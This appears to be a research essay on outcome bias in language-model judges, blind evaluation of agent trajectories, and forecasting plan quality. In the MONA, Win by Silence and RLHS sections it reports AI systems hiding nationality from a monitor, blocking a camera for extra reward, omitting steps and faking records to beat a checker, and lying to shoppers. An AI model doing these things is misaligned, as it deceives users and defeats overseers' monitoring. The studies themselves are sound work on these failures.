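Suppose the hospital does this with 50 records of patients who each had a 60% chance of survival when the doctor made the decision. Thirty of them lived and 20 died. Reviewer A estimates a 60% chance of survival for every patient. If we count any estimate above 50% as a guess that the patient lived, A is right 30 times out of 50. Anyone who knew the odds could do the same, so A's score isn't evidence of a leak.

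Reviewer B says 80% for each patient who lived and 55% for each who died. B also guesses every time that the patient lived, and is also right 30 times, but B's confidence separates the survivors from the dead. The Brier scores show the difference:

A: (30 × 0.4² + 20 × 0.6²) / 50 = 0.24

B: (30 × 0.2² + 20 × 0.55²) / 50 = 0.145

B has found something in the records that the 60% figure doesn't reflect. It could be a leak, such as a note that someone added after a death, or it could be a nurse's remark from before the decision that a patient looked grey and confused. Using the nurse's remark is good forecasting, because the doctor on duty could have read it.

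If B's reasons don't settle the question, the hospital needs an outside comparison, like the one Zhang and Stadie used with language models. The best one would be estimates that other doctors wrote down from the same information on the day of each decision, before anyone could know the result. If those doctors also scored about 0.145, B is probably good at reading records. If they scored 0.24, the hospital should search the files for a leak.

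## What changes when a language-model judge cannot see the final result?

Researchers testing doctors for outcome bias usually show each doctor only one ending of a case, because a doctor who has read one ending remembers it. A language model doesn't remember earlier sessions unless someone supplies that memory, so researchers can show the same model both endings in separate sessions and see whether the score it gives changes.

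A language-model judge scores the work of another system, often an AI agent. An agent uses a language model to carry out a task in steps, such as editing files or issuing refunds. Software records the agent's trajectory, which is the sequence of its reasoning, its actions and what each action returned. The judge receives a prompt containing the task, the trajectory and a scoring guide, and gives a verdict with reasons. Some judges can also use tools to run the agent's code or query the database it changed.

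Suppose an agent has to fix a bug in a program. The judge could learn the result from the agent's last message, where the agent may announce that the bug is gone, or from the output of tests run after the agent has finished. A pass or fail label stored with the trajectory would also reveal it. A reference solution, meaning a fix known to be correct, might too, because the judge can compare it with the agent's fix. For a blind judgment, an editor has to remove all of these. The tests the agent ran along the way should stay, because the agent used their results to decide what to do next.

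### Success and soundness

A judge needs the final test results to decide whether the agent fixed the bug, but not to decide whether the agent's choices were sound. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) gives the example of a customer-support agent that refunds the right amount without first checking that the customer is entitled to it, and so without knowing that the refund is correct.

The opposite happens in an example from *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026), where an agent chooses correctly and still fails. The agent has to export a night's sales records. It picks a tool that worked in 202 of its last 240 runs over one that worked in 145 of 240, but the tool it picks fails with a temporary error.

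A language-model judge asked whether a decision was sound may instead assess whether it succeeded. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists this as a known bias called "fallacy oversight", in which the judge ignores errors in the reasoning and considers only whether the final result is correct. One way to avoid this is to give the two questions to different judges. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026), an audit of clinical AI systems, judges the quality of a decision by what was known when the system made it. A separate check uses later evidence to determine whether the system invented a fact or used one that only became available afterward, but it doesn't score the quality of care.

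### When bad luck becomes a lesson

Some agents write themselves a lesson after each run and read it before the next. If a good choice fails by chance, the agent may write a lesson against repeating it. Nakayashiki tested this with 256 invented tasks, each with two tools and a log of how often each tool had worked. In a scripted earlier run, an agent used either the better or the worse tool, and the run either succeeded or hit a temporary error. A model read this run and wrote a lesson. A new session of the same model then received the log, the earlier run's result and the lesson, and picked a tool for the next run.

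After a chance failure of the better tool, the 11 models picked the worse tool 11.6% of the time on average. When an irrelevant note replaced the lesson, they picked it only 0.4% of the time, even though they still knew about the failure. They were right to disregard the failure, which in the sales example would lower the better tool's success rate from 84.2% to 83.8%, still far above the other tool's 60.4%.

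Some of the switching could be reasonable, since a recent failure might mean that the tool is currently broken. Half of the logs included a statement that failures were independent, one-off events, which ruled out this explanation. The effect was 4.2 percentage points with those logs and 18.1 points with the others, so only the smaller effect is clearly a mistake.

Models also varied widely around the average. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never switched to the worse tool after the better one failed by chance, while Qwen 3.8 Max did so 39.1% of the time. A lucky success by the worse tool had little effect. Models picked that tool again 0.4% of the time with the lesson and 0.3% with the irrelevant note.

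The instructions for writing lessons may explain this asymmetry. They came from a published system, ReasoningBank, which uses a separate prompt for failed runs. Under that prompt, the model has to work out why the run failed, which assumes that something in the run was at fault. When Nakayashiki added an instruction to judge the decision by what was known beforehand, the rate of bad switches fell from 11.6% to 7.5%. Using one prompt for both outcomes, with the option of saying that nothing needed to change, lowered it to 3.1%. Neither change clearly helped Mistral Large 4. Every failure in the experiment was meaningless, so we don't know whether these changes would stop a model from learning that a tool had really broken.

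This evidence about judges is indirect, because the experiment measured the next choice rather than a score for the last one. Nakayashiki cites two more relevant studies. *Hindsight Bias in Clinical Temporal Reasoning* (Matsuura et al., 2026) found that language models' judgments shifted when the models saw a patient's complete timeline. *Exploring the Psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning* (Almeida et al., 2024) repeated an experiment on hindsight in judgments of legal responsibility and found much larger effects in language models than in people. Models have changed a great deal since then, and the differences in Nakayashiki's results suggest that each model needs its own test.

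### Someone else's verdict

A judge can also learn the result from another reviewer's verdict, which may be wrong. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested how much a false verdict affects judges that can check the evidence. They used four judges with tools and five sets of tasks where a program could check whether the agent had succeeded. Each judge evaluated a trajectory three times, and the researchers took the majority verdict. They then added a sentence saying that a domain expert had already reviewed the trajectory and reached the opposite conclusion, and ran the judge three more times.

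The false sentence led a judge to reverse up to 40% of its correct verdicts. In one task, an agent had to move 200 rows of data into a new database. The judge confirmed that all 200 had arrived and scored the run 0.99. With the false sentence in the prompt, it confirmed the same 200 rows but deferred to the expert and failed the run with a score of 0.70. The two Claude judges followed this pattern in 67% and 75% of their harmful reversals, investigating and reaching the correct conclusion before overriding it.

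These two judges reversed themselves more often on the runs they had examined longest, though those may have been the harder cases. The content of the note mattered more. A note that named a source but made no claim had about as much effect as filler text of the same length. A remark from someone who admitted to having only skimmed the trajectory still reversed about one correct verdict in ten. In four of the five sets of tasks, false claims of failure did more damage than false claims of success.

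Brown and colleagues asked their judges whether the task had succeeded, so they didn't measure whether knowing the result changes a judge's rating of the agent's reasoning. Their note was also wrong, whereas a stored success label is usually right. But if a claim about the result can outweigh evidence the judge has just checked, it could plausibly also outweigh the judge's view of the reasoning, which is harder to verify. An editor preparing a blind file should therefore remove earlier verdicts too.

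### Asking a model to forget

Telling a language model to ignore what it has seen may work no better than telling a person to do so. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) describes a test with judges that had seen an earlier score for the same work. Neither an explicit warning nor a request to reason step by step reduced the score's effect, although the researchers tried these remedies on only one model and task.

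In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) asked two models to make yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan, with and without the person's race and gender in the prompt. The prompt without those details shows exactly what the model would decide if it didn't know them, which gave the study a standard for comparison.

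With GPT-4.1, adding race and gender moved the log-odds of a "yes" by an average of 3.85 in one direction or the other. A shift of that size would raise a 50% chance of a "yes" to 98%. Telling the model to ignore race and gender increased the average gap to 4.64, and asking what it would have decided without knowing them increased it to 9.24. The instructions partly reduced the model's tendency to favour particular groups, but they moved its answers further from the ones it gave when it had not seen those details. Even adding a redacted version of the case to the same conversation, and asking the model to consider only that version, left a gap of 7.25.

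Sending the redacted case to a fresh copy of the model works because text that the copy never receives can't influence it. Christian and Mazor call this self-blinding when the model does it for itself, and they gave both models a tool for consulting a fresh copy. When told to ignore race and gender, GPT-4.1 used the tool only 24% of the time. Its redacted prompts never stated the person's race or gender, but a third of them contained a gendered pronoun. The experiments covered race, gender and users' opinions, but not outcomes. Still, someone who wants a blind score should redact the file outside the judge's conversation and check the redaction.

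It may also help for a judge to record its assessment before seeing the result. In *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (Bui, 2026), agents listed their main claims, the evidence for each and their confidence before reading a user's complaint. In one set of code reviews, mistaken complaints led five Gemini models to abandon correct work in 8.9% to 28.4% of cases without the list, and in at most 0.23% with it. Writing the list after reading the complaint gave very little of the benefit. The study tested agents defending their own work against complaints, rather than judges learning results, but a judge could follow the same order by scoring the reasoning before it sees how the task ended.

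### Flagging a fault without detecting it

Mohammadi shows that recall, the obvious measure of how well a blind judge finds unsound choices, can make the judge look good at finding faults it cannot see. Recall is the share of faulty runs that the judge flags.

The test uses a simulated customer-support desk with a written procedure. The agent must verify the customer, look up the order, read the refund policy and check eligibility. It must then either refund the exact amount or pass the case to a person, and send a truthful reply. A script that follows the procedure produced 100 clean runs. A program made 300 faulty runs, each by changing one step of a clean run and replaying the rest. Of these faults, 175 were silent, meaning the case still ended in the correct refund or referral, and 125 were loud, meaning it didn't.

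One judge, a model with 14 billion parameters, saw only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. It flagged 84% of the loud faults and 45% of the silent ones. However, four of the six kinds of fault left the reply exactly as it was in the clean run, so the judge couldn't have told those faulty runs from clean ones. Its recall on those four kinds still ranged from 34% to 76% because it also flagged many clean runs.

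For example, it flagged 13 of 17 clean runs in which the agent correctly refunded the full price. If the agent had skipped the eligibility check in all 17, the replies would be the same and the judge would flag the same 13. Its recall would be 76%, and it would have detected nothing. Mohammadi therefore compares each faulty run with the clean run it came from:

paired discrimination = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their clean versions flagged

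In the example this is 76% − 76%, or 0. Across all the silent faults, the judge with 45% recall had a paired discrimination of only 0.048. For loud faults the figure was 0.393, less than half of what the 84% suggests. The other judges show how misleading recall can be:

| Judge | Faulty runs flagged | Clean runs flagged | Paired discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B model, request and reply only | 61% | 33% | 0.163 |
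| 14B model, told to check every step | 86% | 0% | 0.829 |
| Majority of three such checks | 84% | 1% | 0.813 |
| 8B model, told to check every step | 99% | 100% | −0.012 |
| Fixed rules, no language model | 67% | 0% | 0.602 |

The smaller 8B model had the highest recall because it flagged 397 of the 400 runs. Subtracting the second column from the first would also be misleading. It would give 0.28 instead of 0.163 for the judge that saw only the reply, because the faulty runs included more of the situations in which that judge tends to flag everything.

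When Mohammadi repeated the test with a newer version of the software that runs the model, the reply-only judge's recall on the four invisible kinds of fault fell from 34–76% to 20–26%, while its paired discrimination stayed at zero.

The judge's score also depended on the question it was asked. The 14B model scored 0.69 on faults that left the reply unchanged when it saw every step but was asked only about the reply, and 1.00 when it was told to check each step. Yet it rarely checked the reply against those steps. In some runs, the agent followed the procedure but then added an invented promise, such as saying it had cancelled a subscription that appears nowhere in the record. The judge caught one wording all eight times, but caught the other three only once in 42 runs.

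The advantage of checking steps may be smaller outside the simulation's artificial faults. Mohammadi also let a model handle 60 cases by itself, and the fixed rules and an outcome check found faults in 13. In all 13, the agent stopped too early, which usually shows in the reply. The reply-only judge flagged 11 of these 13 cases and 18 of the other 47, while the step-checking judge flagged 6 of the 13 and 4 of the 47. The reply-only judge's flag rate was thus 46 percentage points higher for faulty runs than for apparently clean ones, compared with 38 points for the step-checking judge, but 13 faulty cases are too few to rank the two.

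All of these judges could see the outcome. The step-checking judge read the whole trajectory, including the refund and the reply. The experiment therefore shows that a judge needs to see the steps to find faults in them, but it doesn't show whether the same judge would do better or worse if the result were hidden.

### What has to stay in the file

Hiding the wrong material from a judge can keep it from finding errors. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) calls a judge "blind" when it can't see what the work was supposed to follow, such as its sources or instructions. In one example, a system had to use three passages it had retrieved to answer a question about the cost of adding a second floor to a house. It replied that the passages didn't give enough information. A judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong in three attempts. When the same judge was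 shown the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a price range.

Using a more capable judge didn't make up for the missing sources. On one set of texts, the most capable judge scored 0.217 without the sources, while a mid-range judge scored 0.336 with them, on a measure that combines the share of errors found with the share of complaints that are justified. Feedback from a judge without the instructions could also make work worse. A system that revised its work in response to such feedback went from meeting 84% of its requirements to meeting 70%. When told only to revise, with no feedback, it reached 87%.

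A judge given only the most relevant 11% of a source still found 98% of the errors it found with the whole source. This suggests that a blind judge of a trajectory needs the task, the rules and the evidence available at each decision, but perhaps not every page the agent opened.

Whether to include the correct answer is less obvious. In failure attribution, a judge reads a failed run and must find the step or agent that caused the failure. The request itself reveals that the run failed, so hiding the test output doesn't blind the judge to the outcome, just as a reviewer of hospital deaths always knows that the patient died. The correct answer could still help the judge find where the agent went wrong. Kumar and colleagues found that a reference answer helped with questions that have a single right answer. But with news summaries, where many versions are acceptable, giving the judge the article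 improved precision, and adding a correct reference summary removed 82% of that gain. A reference solution might similarly lead a judge to penalize an agent for taking a different but sound route.

The scoring guide also needs a category for bad decisions. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied the judge attached to a food-ordering agent. The judge scored only whether the agent understood the customer's intent, matched the brand's voice and personalized the reply. In 220 conversations, it wrote 114 notes about orders confirmed wrongly or items mixed up in the cart, and it scored 113 of these under brand voice. None of these notes stopped a release, because the automatic check that could do so ignored the judge's scores.

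Without the result, the judge also relies more on the agent's written reasoning, which can be persuasive and wrong. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, asked judges whether answers to factual questions were correct, with and without the reasoning behind them. In one set, where only 23.2% of the answers were correct, a small model, Qwen3-8B, accepted 57.8% of all the answers when it saw them alone and 88.0% when it also saw the reasoning. Seeing the reasoning made Claude Sonnet 4.5 stricter and raised its share of correct verdicts from 75.8% to 84.0%, but it also rejected about 44% of the correct answers, up from about 9%. These judges were checking facts rather than decisions, but a blind judge of decisions could make either mistake.

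### Testing a redacted trajectory

Deleting the words that state a result may not remove the information about it. Zhu, Li and Mao (2026), in *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, examined tests in which a language model reads a patient's case and names the diagnosis. The case descriptions usually come from notes that doctors wrote after they knew the diagnosis. Four models were right 25.4% of the time when given information recorded on or before arrival, 39.7% when given a typical test summary, and 45.3% when given the history from the discharge notes.

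When the researchers deleted the names of diagnoses from all three texts, accuracy fell by a few points, but the gaps stayed the same. Other words still pointed to the answer, such as "melena", the black stools that bleeding in the gut can cause. Some of the gap comes from history that a doctor would take at the bedside but that the arrival record lacks, so the gap is an upper bound on the effect of hindsight. Zhu and colleagues also warn that a placeholder for a deleted name can itself become a clue. Cutting a trajectory at the decision is safer than searching the later text for words to remove.

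Nobody seems to have fully tested whether redacting the result makes a language model a fairer judge of an agent's decisions. Nakayashiki swapped results but didn't collect scores for the decisions. Mohammadi matched faulty runs with clean ones but never hid the result from a judge that could see the steps. A full test could combine swapped results with matched faulty and clean runs.

A test for outcome bias would start with pairs of trajectories identical except for the result, such as the sales export with a success in one version and a temporary error in the other. As in Baron and Hershey's experiments, the result has to be a matter of chance and the file has to state the odds. The judge scores the agent's choice in each version in a separate session. Suppose the average score is 8.1 out of 10 after success and 6.9 after failure. The gap of 1.2 points measures outcome bias, provided it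 is larger than the variation between repeated scores for the same file.

The researchers would then redact the files. If they cut each one at the decision, the two versions become identical and the bias has to disappear. Redaction is harder when a file keeps later steps so that the judge can also rate how the agent handled a setback. In that case, the researchers should measure the gap between the two versions' scores again and ask the judge, after it has scored the first choice, to guess the result. The 100 pairs contain 200 files, half of them successes, and the odds of success at the time of the choice were the same within each pair. A judge with no clues would therefore rarely guess more than about 115 right. If it gets 130, the later steps are revealing the result. Redaction also can't hide the result from a judge whose training data included the case.

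The last step is to check that the judge can still find faults. Suppose that with the full file it flags 80% of faulty runs and 10% of their clean versions. With the redacted file, it flags 78% and 35%. Recall hardly changed, but paired discrimination fell from 0.70 to 0.43. The redaction may have removed the outcome bias, but it also removed evidence the judge needed.

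## Can AI judges score plans before they are carried out?

If a judge scores a plan before anyone carries it out, the result cannot influence the score, and researchers can later compare the two. Reliable advance scores would also save money, because a company or laboratory can think of far more plans than it can try.

An advance score is useful only if it predicts something, but even a perfect judge of decisions may predict results poorly when luck matters. Suppose half of a hospital's patients get a treatment with a 90% survival rate and the other half get one with an 80% survival rate. If a judge recognised the better choice every time, its scores would still have a correlation of only 0.14 with survival, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. A fair test of a judge therefore needs results in which luck mostly averages out.

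### Predicting which changes raise sales

Online shops can get such results from A/B tests, which randomly assign users to the old or new version of a service. *A/B Agent* (Jiang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent, developed with the Chinese video company Kuaishou, that proposes changes to how a shopping app recommends products. A language-model judge scores each proposal from its description. It rates correctness (whether the proposal is technically sound and suits the situation), evidence, completeness, feasibility and novelty, and gives a separate overall score.

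The team compared these scores with the results of online tests. The correlation was 0.742 for correctness and 0.668 for the overall score. A strategy with a correctness score two standard deviations above the mean should therefore, on average, produce a result about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. If we pick one strategy that improved the main business measure and one that harmed it, the first has the higher correctness score 88% of the time. The results probably weren't in the judge's training data, since they came from a company's internal experiments.

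The article doesn't give the number of strategies compared. With 20, the true correlation for correctness could plausibly be from 0.45 to 0.89, and with 200, from 0.67 to 0.80. Jiang's team writes that every dimension predicted the results, but the table of correlations leaves out novelty.

The strategies were also a selected group, because somebody had chosen to test them online. They seem to have been weaker than the agent's proposals, which had an average overall score of about 8.1, compared with 6.04 for the successful strategies and 4.19 for the unsuccessful ones. Telling a poor strategy from a decent one may be much easier than ranking several polished ones. The agent also revises its proposals using feedback from a separate set of AI judges, which could raise the proposals' scores without improving their results.

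Kuaishou still runs A/B tests of the chosen strategies on real users. The agent's fifth strategy raised the value of goods sold by 4.8%, with an uncertainty range of 2.4% to 7.3%. Its first strategy had an estimated effect of 1.1%, with a range of −3.4% to 5.6%, so even an A/B test may not show whether a plan worked.

### Research ideas before and after the work

Human experts did much worse at rating research ideas. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out ideas for new ways of prompting language models, 24 generated by a language model and 19 written by human experts. Each researcher got a random idea within their preferred topics, spent about 100 hours on it and wrote a short paper. Experts had already rated the ideas on a ten-point scale, and a new group of experts rated the finished projects without knowing whether a person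 or a model had supplied the idea.

| Rating | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The AI ideas scored clearly higher than the human ideas before the projects were carried out. Afterwards, the human ideas scored higher on every measure, but the differences were too small to be conclusive with 43 projects.

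The averages for human ideas were stable, but the experts showed little ability to predict which ones would work. The correlation between expected and actual effectiveness was 0.02 for human ideas and 0.17 for AI ideas. The samples were small, so the true figure for AI ideas could be anywhere from about −0.25 to 0.54. Even the top of that range is well below the 0.742 at Kuaishou, but the two studies used different tasks and judges, so they don't show that models predict better than people.

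Many of the first reviewers assumed that the method would work. One wrote, "Assuming the experiments are successful and thorough, it would be a solid paper". Reviewers in the political science pilot of results-free review imagined a null result instead. Either assumption can distort a blind rating, so it may help to ask separately how likely the plan is to work and how valuable each result would be.

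Six of the AI ideas also called for people to evaluate a model's output, but the researchers used automatic scoring instead to save time and money. A reviewer had praised one of these planned evaluations, a study with native speakers, as a possible major contribution. Leaving out these six ideas didn't change the main findings.

The later ratings aren't a perfect standard either, because those reviewers knew the results. They rated the AI ideas a point lower for novelty than the first group had, yet an idea doesn't become less original when an experiment fails. They may have found more earlier work or noticed how little a finished project added, but some of the drop could also be outcome bias.

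### Which of two ideas will win?

Researchers can avoid ratings by asking an AI model which of two methods will score higher on a standard test. For *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected such pairs from conference papers and removed the results from the descriptions. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and let it search older papers. It then picked the winner in 77% of 1,585 new pairs, each with at least one method published after the model's training data ended.

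Without this training, GPT-4.1 scored 51.9%. The team describes this as no better than guessing, which may be too harsh, because they asked about each pair twice, with the order of the ideas swapped, and counted inconsistent answers as wrong. Guessing at random each time would score only 25%. If GPT-4.1 was consistent on 80% of the pairs, for example, it was right on 65% of those.

The comparison with people used just 45 pairs. The trained system got 29 right, and the majority vote of five experts got 22. The gap of seven pairs could be due to chance. Each expert also spent only about nine minutes on a pair.

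In another test, the system compared 33 unpublished ideas with existing methods and got 21 right. Someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about 8% of the time. A program that always chose the existing method would be right whenever the new idea failed, so the result means little unless we know how often the new ideas failed.

Published papers usually report that their new method wins, so a forecaster might also do well by favouring the newer idea without understanding it. Wen's team found that the system was about equally accurate whether or not the newer idea had won. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas did not mislead it either. But across 289 other features, such as how specialised an idea was, its average accuracy was 81.3% when the feature favoured the winner and 68.5% when it didn't. The system therefore seems to rely somewhat on surface clues, though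 harder pairs could explain part of the difference.

In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) report that a model much smaller than GPT-5 scored 77.1%, while GPT-5 scored 61.1%. Their main test left out near-ties. Its papers also covered the same years as the training pairs, so the models might already have read some of the results. To address that possibility, the researchers built another test from papers published since 2024.

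In both studies, the most accurate version gave a verdict without explaining it. The small model's accuracy fell to about 71% when it also had to explain its choice, and GPT-4.1's fell to 48% when Wen's team trained it on reasoning it had generated itself. A forecast without reasons may be enough for a laboratory choosing what to try next, but people can't use it to tell whether a plan's reasoning is sound or to improve the plan.

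Other tests compare AI judges' ratings with people's opinions instead of actual results. *SoundnessBench* (2026) reconstructs 1,099 research proposals from conference papers and hides their findings. Twelve leading models were too optimistic when given an ordinary prompt and too strict when given an aggressive one. The correct answers came from conference reviewers, who had normally read the full papers. If good results made those reviewers more generous about the methods, as they did in Leopold's experiment with surgeons, an AI judge could be marked wrong for not sharing their outcome bias. For 327 proposals, the benchmark also has ratings from experts who saw only the proposal. These ratings are a better standard for a blind judge.

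*Can LLM design high-quality experiments?* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used a model to grade experimental plans by comparing them with the designs used in published papers. This measures how closely a plan resembles an accepted design, so a different plan could get a low grade even if it would have worked just as well.

### Leaving out the hard part

When people or AI systems are rewarded for a plan's score, they have a reason to raise the score without improving the plan. *Win by Silence* (Manchuliantsau, 2026) examines a simple way to do this, which is to leave out a necessary step.

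The scorer in question works backwards through a startup's plan. The value at each step is the chance that the step succeeds, multiplied by the value of what follows, minus the cost of the step:

value of a step = (chance of success × value of the next step) − cost

Suppose a company has to build a medical device, get it approved and launch it. If the launch succeeds, the company will be worth $20 million.

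| Step | Cost | Chance of success | Value at this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build the device | $1 million | 80% | 0.8 × 2.5 − 1 = $1 million |
| Get approval | $2 million | 50% | 0.5 × 9 − 2 = $2.5 million |
| Launch | $3 million | 60% | 0.6 × 20 − 3 = $9 million |

The plan scores $1 million. If its author deletes the approval step, building the device seems to lead straight to the launch, and the score rises to 0.8 × 9 − 1, or $6.2 million. The company still needs approval. The formula for the gain is

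gain = chance of reaching the step × (its cost + its chance of failure × value of the next step)

which here is 0.8 × (2 + 0.5 × 9), or $5.2 million. Of this, $1.6 million comes from hiding a cost and $3.6 million from hiding a risk. Deletion doesn't always pay. If the later steps are expected to lose money, removing a risky earlier step makes the plan more likely to reach them, which can lower the score.

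Manchuliantsau tried all 57 deletions that the rules allowed in 26 plans. The score rose in 27 cases, including at least one in every plan. A language model found by itself that leaving out necessary work could raise the score. When told to improve the scores and allowed to add, merge or remove steps, it wrote versions of 21 of the 26 plans that skipped necessary work but scored higher than the originals.

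A language model can identify the less complete of two plans and still choose it as the better one. Manchuliantsau gave a model the honest and shortened versions of each plan, together with the background information. It chose the honest version as more complete in all 26 pairs, but when asked which plan was better, it chose the shortened version in all 26. Leaving out the step had improved the plan's economics, and this seems to have outweighed the omission. An evaluator who asks only which plan is better would not learn that the model also judges the shortened version less complete.

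The proposed remedy, called GATE, checks for gaps before releasing a score. A model first converts the plan into a record of the company's situation before and after each step. Ordinary code then checks that the listed work covers every claimed change. If the device goes from unapproved to approved but no step obtains approval, GATE withholds the score and lists what is missing. It blocked all 26 shortened plans and none of the honest ones. The test design partly guaranteed this result, because the honest plans supplied the records that GATE used to check them.

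GATE also changed how the model tried to improve its scores. Without GATE, the model found a better-scoring plan with no gaps in one of 26 cases. With feedback from GATE on what was missing, it found such a plan in 13 cases. But it still produced high-scoring plans with gaps in 17 cases, and some of those plans passed the check.

A model that knows how GATE works can defeat it by writing records that are consistent but empty. For example, it could claim that the launch step includes approval without describing any of the work. In a test with six plans, such a model got past the check every time, even after Manchuliantsau strengthened the check. Setting minimum costs for large claimed changes reduced the benefit of cheating, but with every safeguard in place, three of the six evasive plans still outscored the honest ones.

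These findings come from one scoring formula and 26 startup plans, and only one judge compared the paired plans, answering each question once. The arithmetic holds for any scorer of this form, but the 26 out of 26 result may not hold for other judges or other kinds of plan.

### Rewarding one step at a time

Scoring errors matter more when developers use the scores to train a system. In reinforcement learning, a system tries different actions, and training makes the rewarded ones more common. If the reward is flawed, the system can learn to exploit the flaw, which researchers call reward hacking.

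Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way to prevent reward hacks that take several steps. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, and most of the work took place at Google DeepMind. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with its immediate reward and with the rewards that come later:

credit = reward now + later rewards

MONA replaces the later rewards with an overseer's forecast:

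credit = reward now + overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be

Suppose an AI system has to write tests for a program and then write the program. The procedure is as follows:

1. The system writes the tests.
2. An overseer scores them and estimates how much they will help with the rest of the task, without seeing what the system does next.
3. Training adjusts the test-writing according to that score alone.
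4. The system writes the program, and training adjusts this second action according to its own score.

In a simple example, easy tests and thorough tests both get 0.9 from an overseer who checks only that they are correct. The program then scores 1.0 if the tests are easy and 0.6 if they are thorough. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the easy tests with 1.9 and the thorough ones with 1.5, so the system learns to write easy tests. MONA credits both with 0.9, so the system gains nothing by making the tests easy. If the overseer also values thoroughness, the thorough tests get more credit than the easy ones.

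Farquhar's team ran this experiment with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. After ordinary training, the model wrote simple tests and programs that passed them but did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. With MONA, the model earned less reward in training but wrote better programs.

In the second experiment, the system had to summarise a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan from its own summary. The researchers set up the data so that nationality always predicted the correct answer, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the system learned to convey nationality covertly through its tone, for example by describing an English teacher's finances more doubtfully than an identical Welsh teacher's. When the researchers changed only the nationality,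 its performance fell sharply. With MONA, changing the nationality made no difference, and the system did about as well as it could without using nationality.

The third experiment used a simple grid where a program earns a reward for pushing a box into a hole. A camera ends the game after one box, but the program can block the camera and push in a second. It learned to do this when training accounted for enough future steps, but not when training accounted for only one.

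MONA works only if the overseer's forecast is outcome-blind, meaning it does not depend on what follows. Otherwise the system can learn from results to do things the overseer would never have approved. In one test, a fixed copy of the model made the loan decision from each summary, and the quality of that decision served as the forecast. The system again learned to hide nationality in the summary, because this improved the decision and earned approval.

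MONA can also prevent a system from learning good strategies that its overseer doesn't understand. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol with the help of a move that experts at first took for a mistake. An overseer who shared their view would have discouraged it. When the researchers made the forecasts in the grid experiment less accurate, the program needed to look further ahead to do the task well. All three tasks had rewards that a system could exploit, so they don't show how much performance MONA would lose where the reward is accurate.

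MONA doesn't prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing a program that contains the expected answers to the tests. It also leaves the system with an incentive to mislead the overseer about the step being judged. In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised developers to rely on better monitoring for the systems that existed then and to keep MONA for more capable ones.

### Rating after simulated consequences

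*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is about this kind of misleading. Developers often train chatbots on ratings that people give right after a conversation. If a shopper wants an 8K television and the chatbot falsely says that one model has 8K resolution, the shopper may leave happy and give a high rating, and training then rewards the chatbot for the lie.

The alternative, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, delays the rating until the evaluator has seen a simulated outcome. A simulated shopper decides what to buy, and a model simulates what happens next, including whether the television meets the shopper's needs. This doesn't require a real purchase, so the evaluator still rates the conversation before any real outcome exists.

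In the training experiments, a language model played both the shopper and the evaluator. The researchers measured how well each purchase served the shopper, from −1 for a product that didn't meet the requirement to 1 for the cheapest one that did. Training the chatbot on immediate ratings made shoppers increasingly satisfied, but their purchases served them worse. Training it on ratings given after simulated consequences improved both satisfaction and how well the purchases served shoppers.

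The team then tested the trained chatbots on 200 people, half of them with each kind of chatbot. Participants chose a product using answers the chatbots had written in advance, then learned whether the product met their requirement.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the result (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction afterwards (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
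| Value of the purchase (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings were almost the same for both chatbots, so no one could have identified the one that gave bad advice from those ratings alone. The scenarios were short and simple, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a decision with consequences over many stages would be harder to simulate.

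### When a forecast beats a simulation

The two methods seem to conflict on whether a judge should see results, but differences between the experiments explain most of the disagreement. Farquhar's team responds directly to RLHS, arguing that for very capable future systems it is safer to rely on forecasts and use other methods against deception within a single step.

MONA's overseer can read the tests and judge whether they are correct. The shopper can't judge the chatbot's claim, because only the chatbot can see the product details. The simulated purchase helps by revealing a fact the chatbot already knew during the conversation, so by Baron and Hershey's reasoning, using it isn't outcome bias. An evaluator who saw the product details could presumably have caught the lie without a simulated purchase.

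The methods also differ in whether the system can manipulate the result. A chatbot can persuade someone to buy a television but can't change its resolution. Liang's team keeps the simulator's information about the products separate from the chatbot's claims, so lying about a television doesn't change its simulated quality. In the loan experiment, the system writes the summary that determines the decision, so judging the summary by that decision rewards the hidden message.

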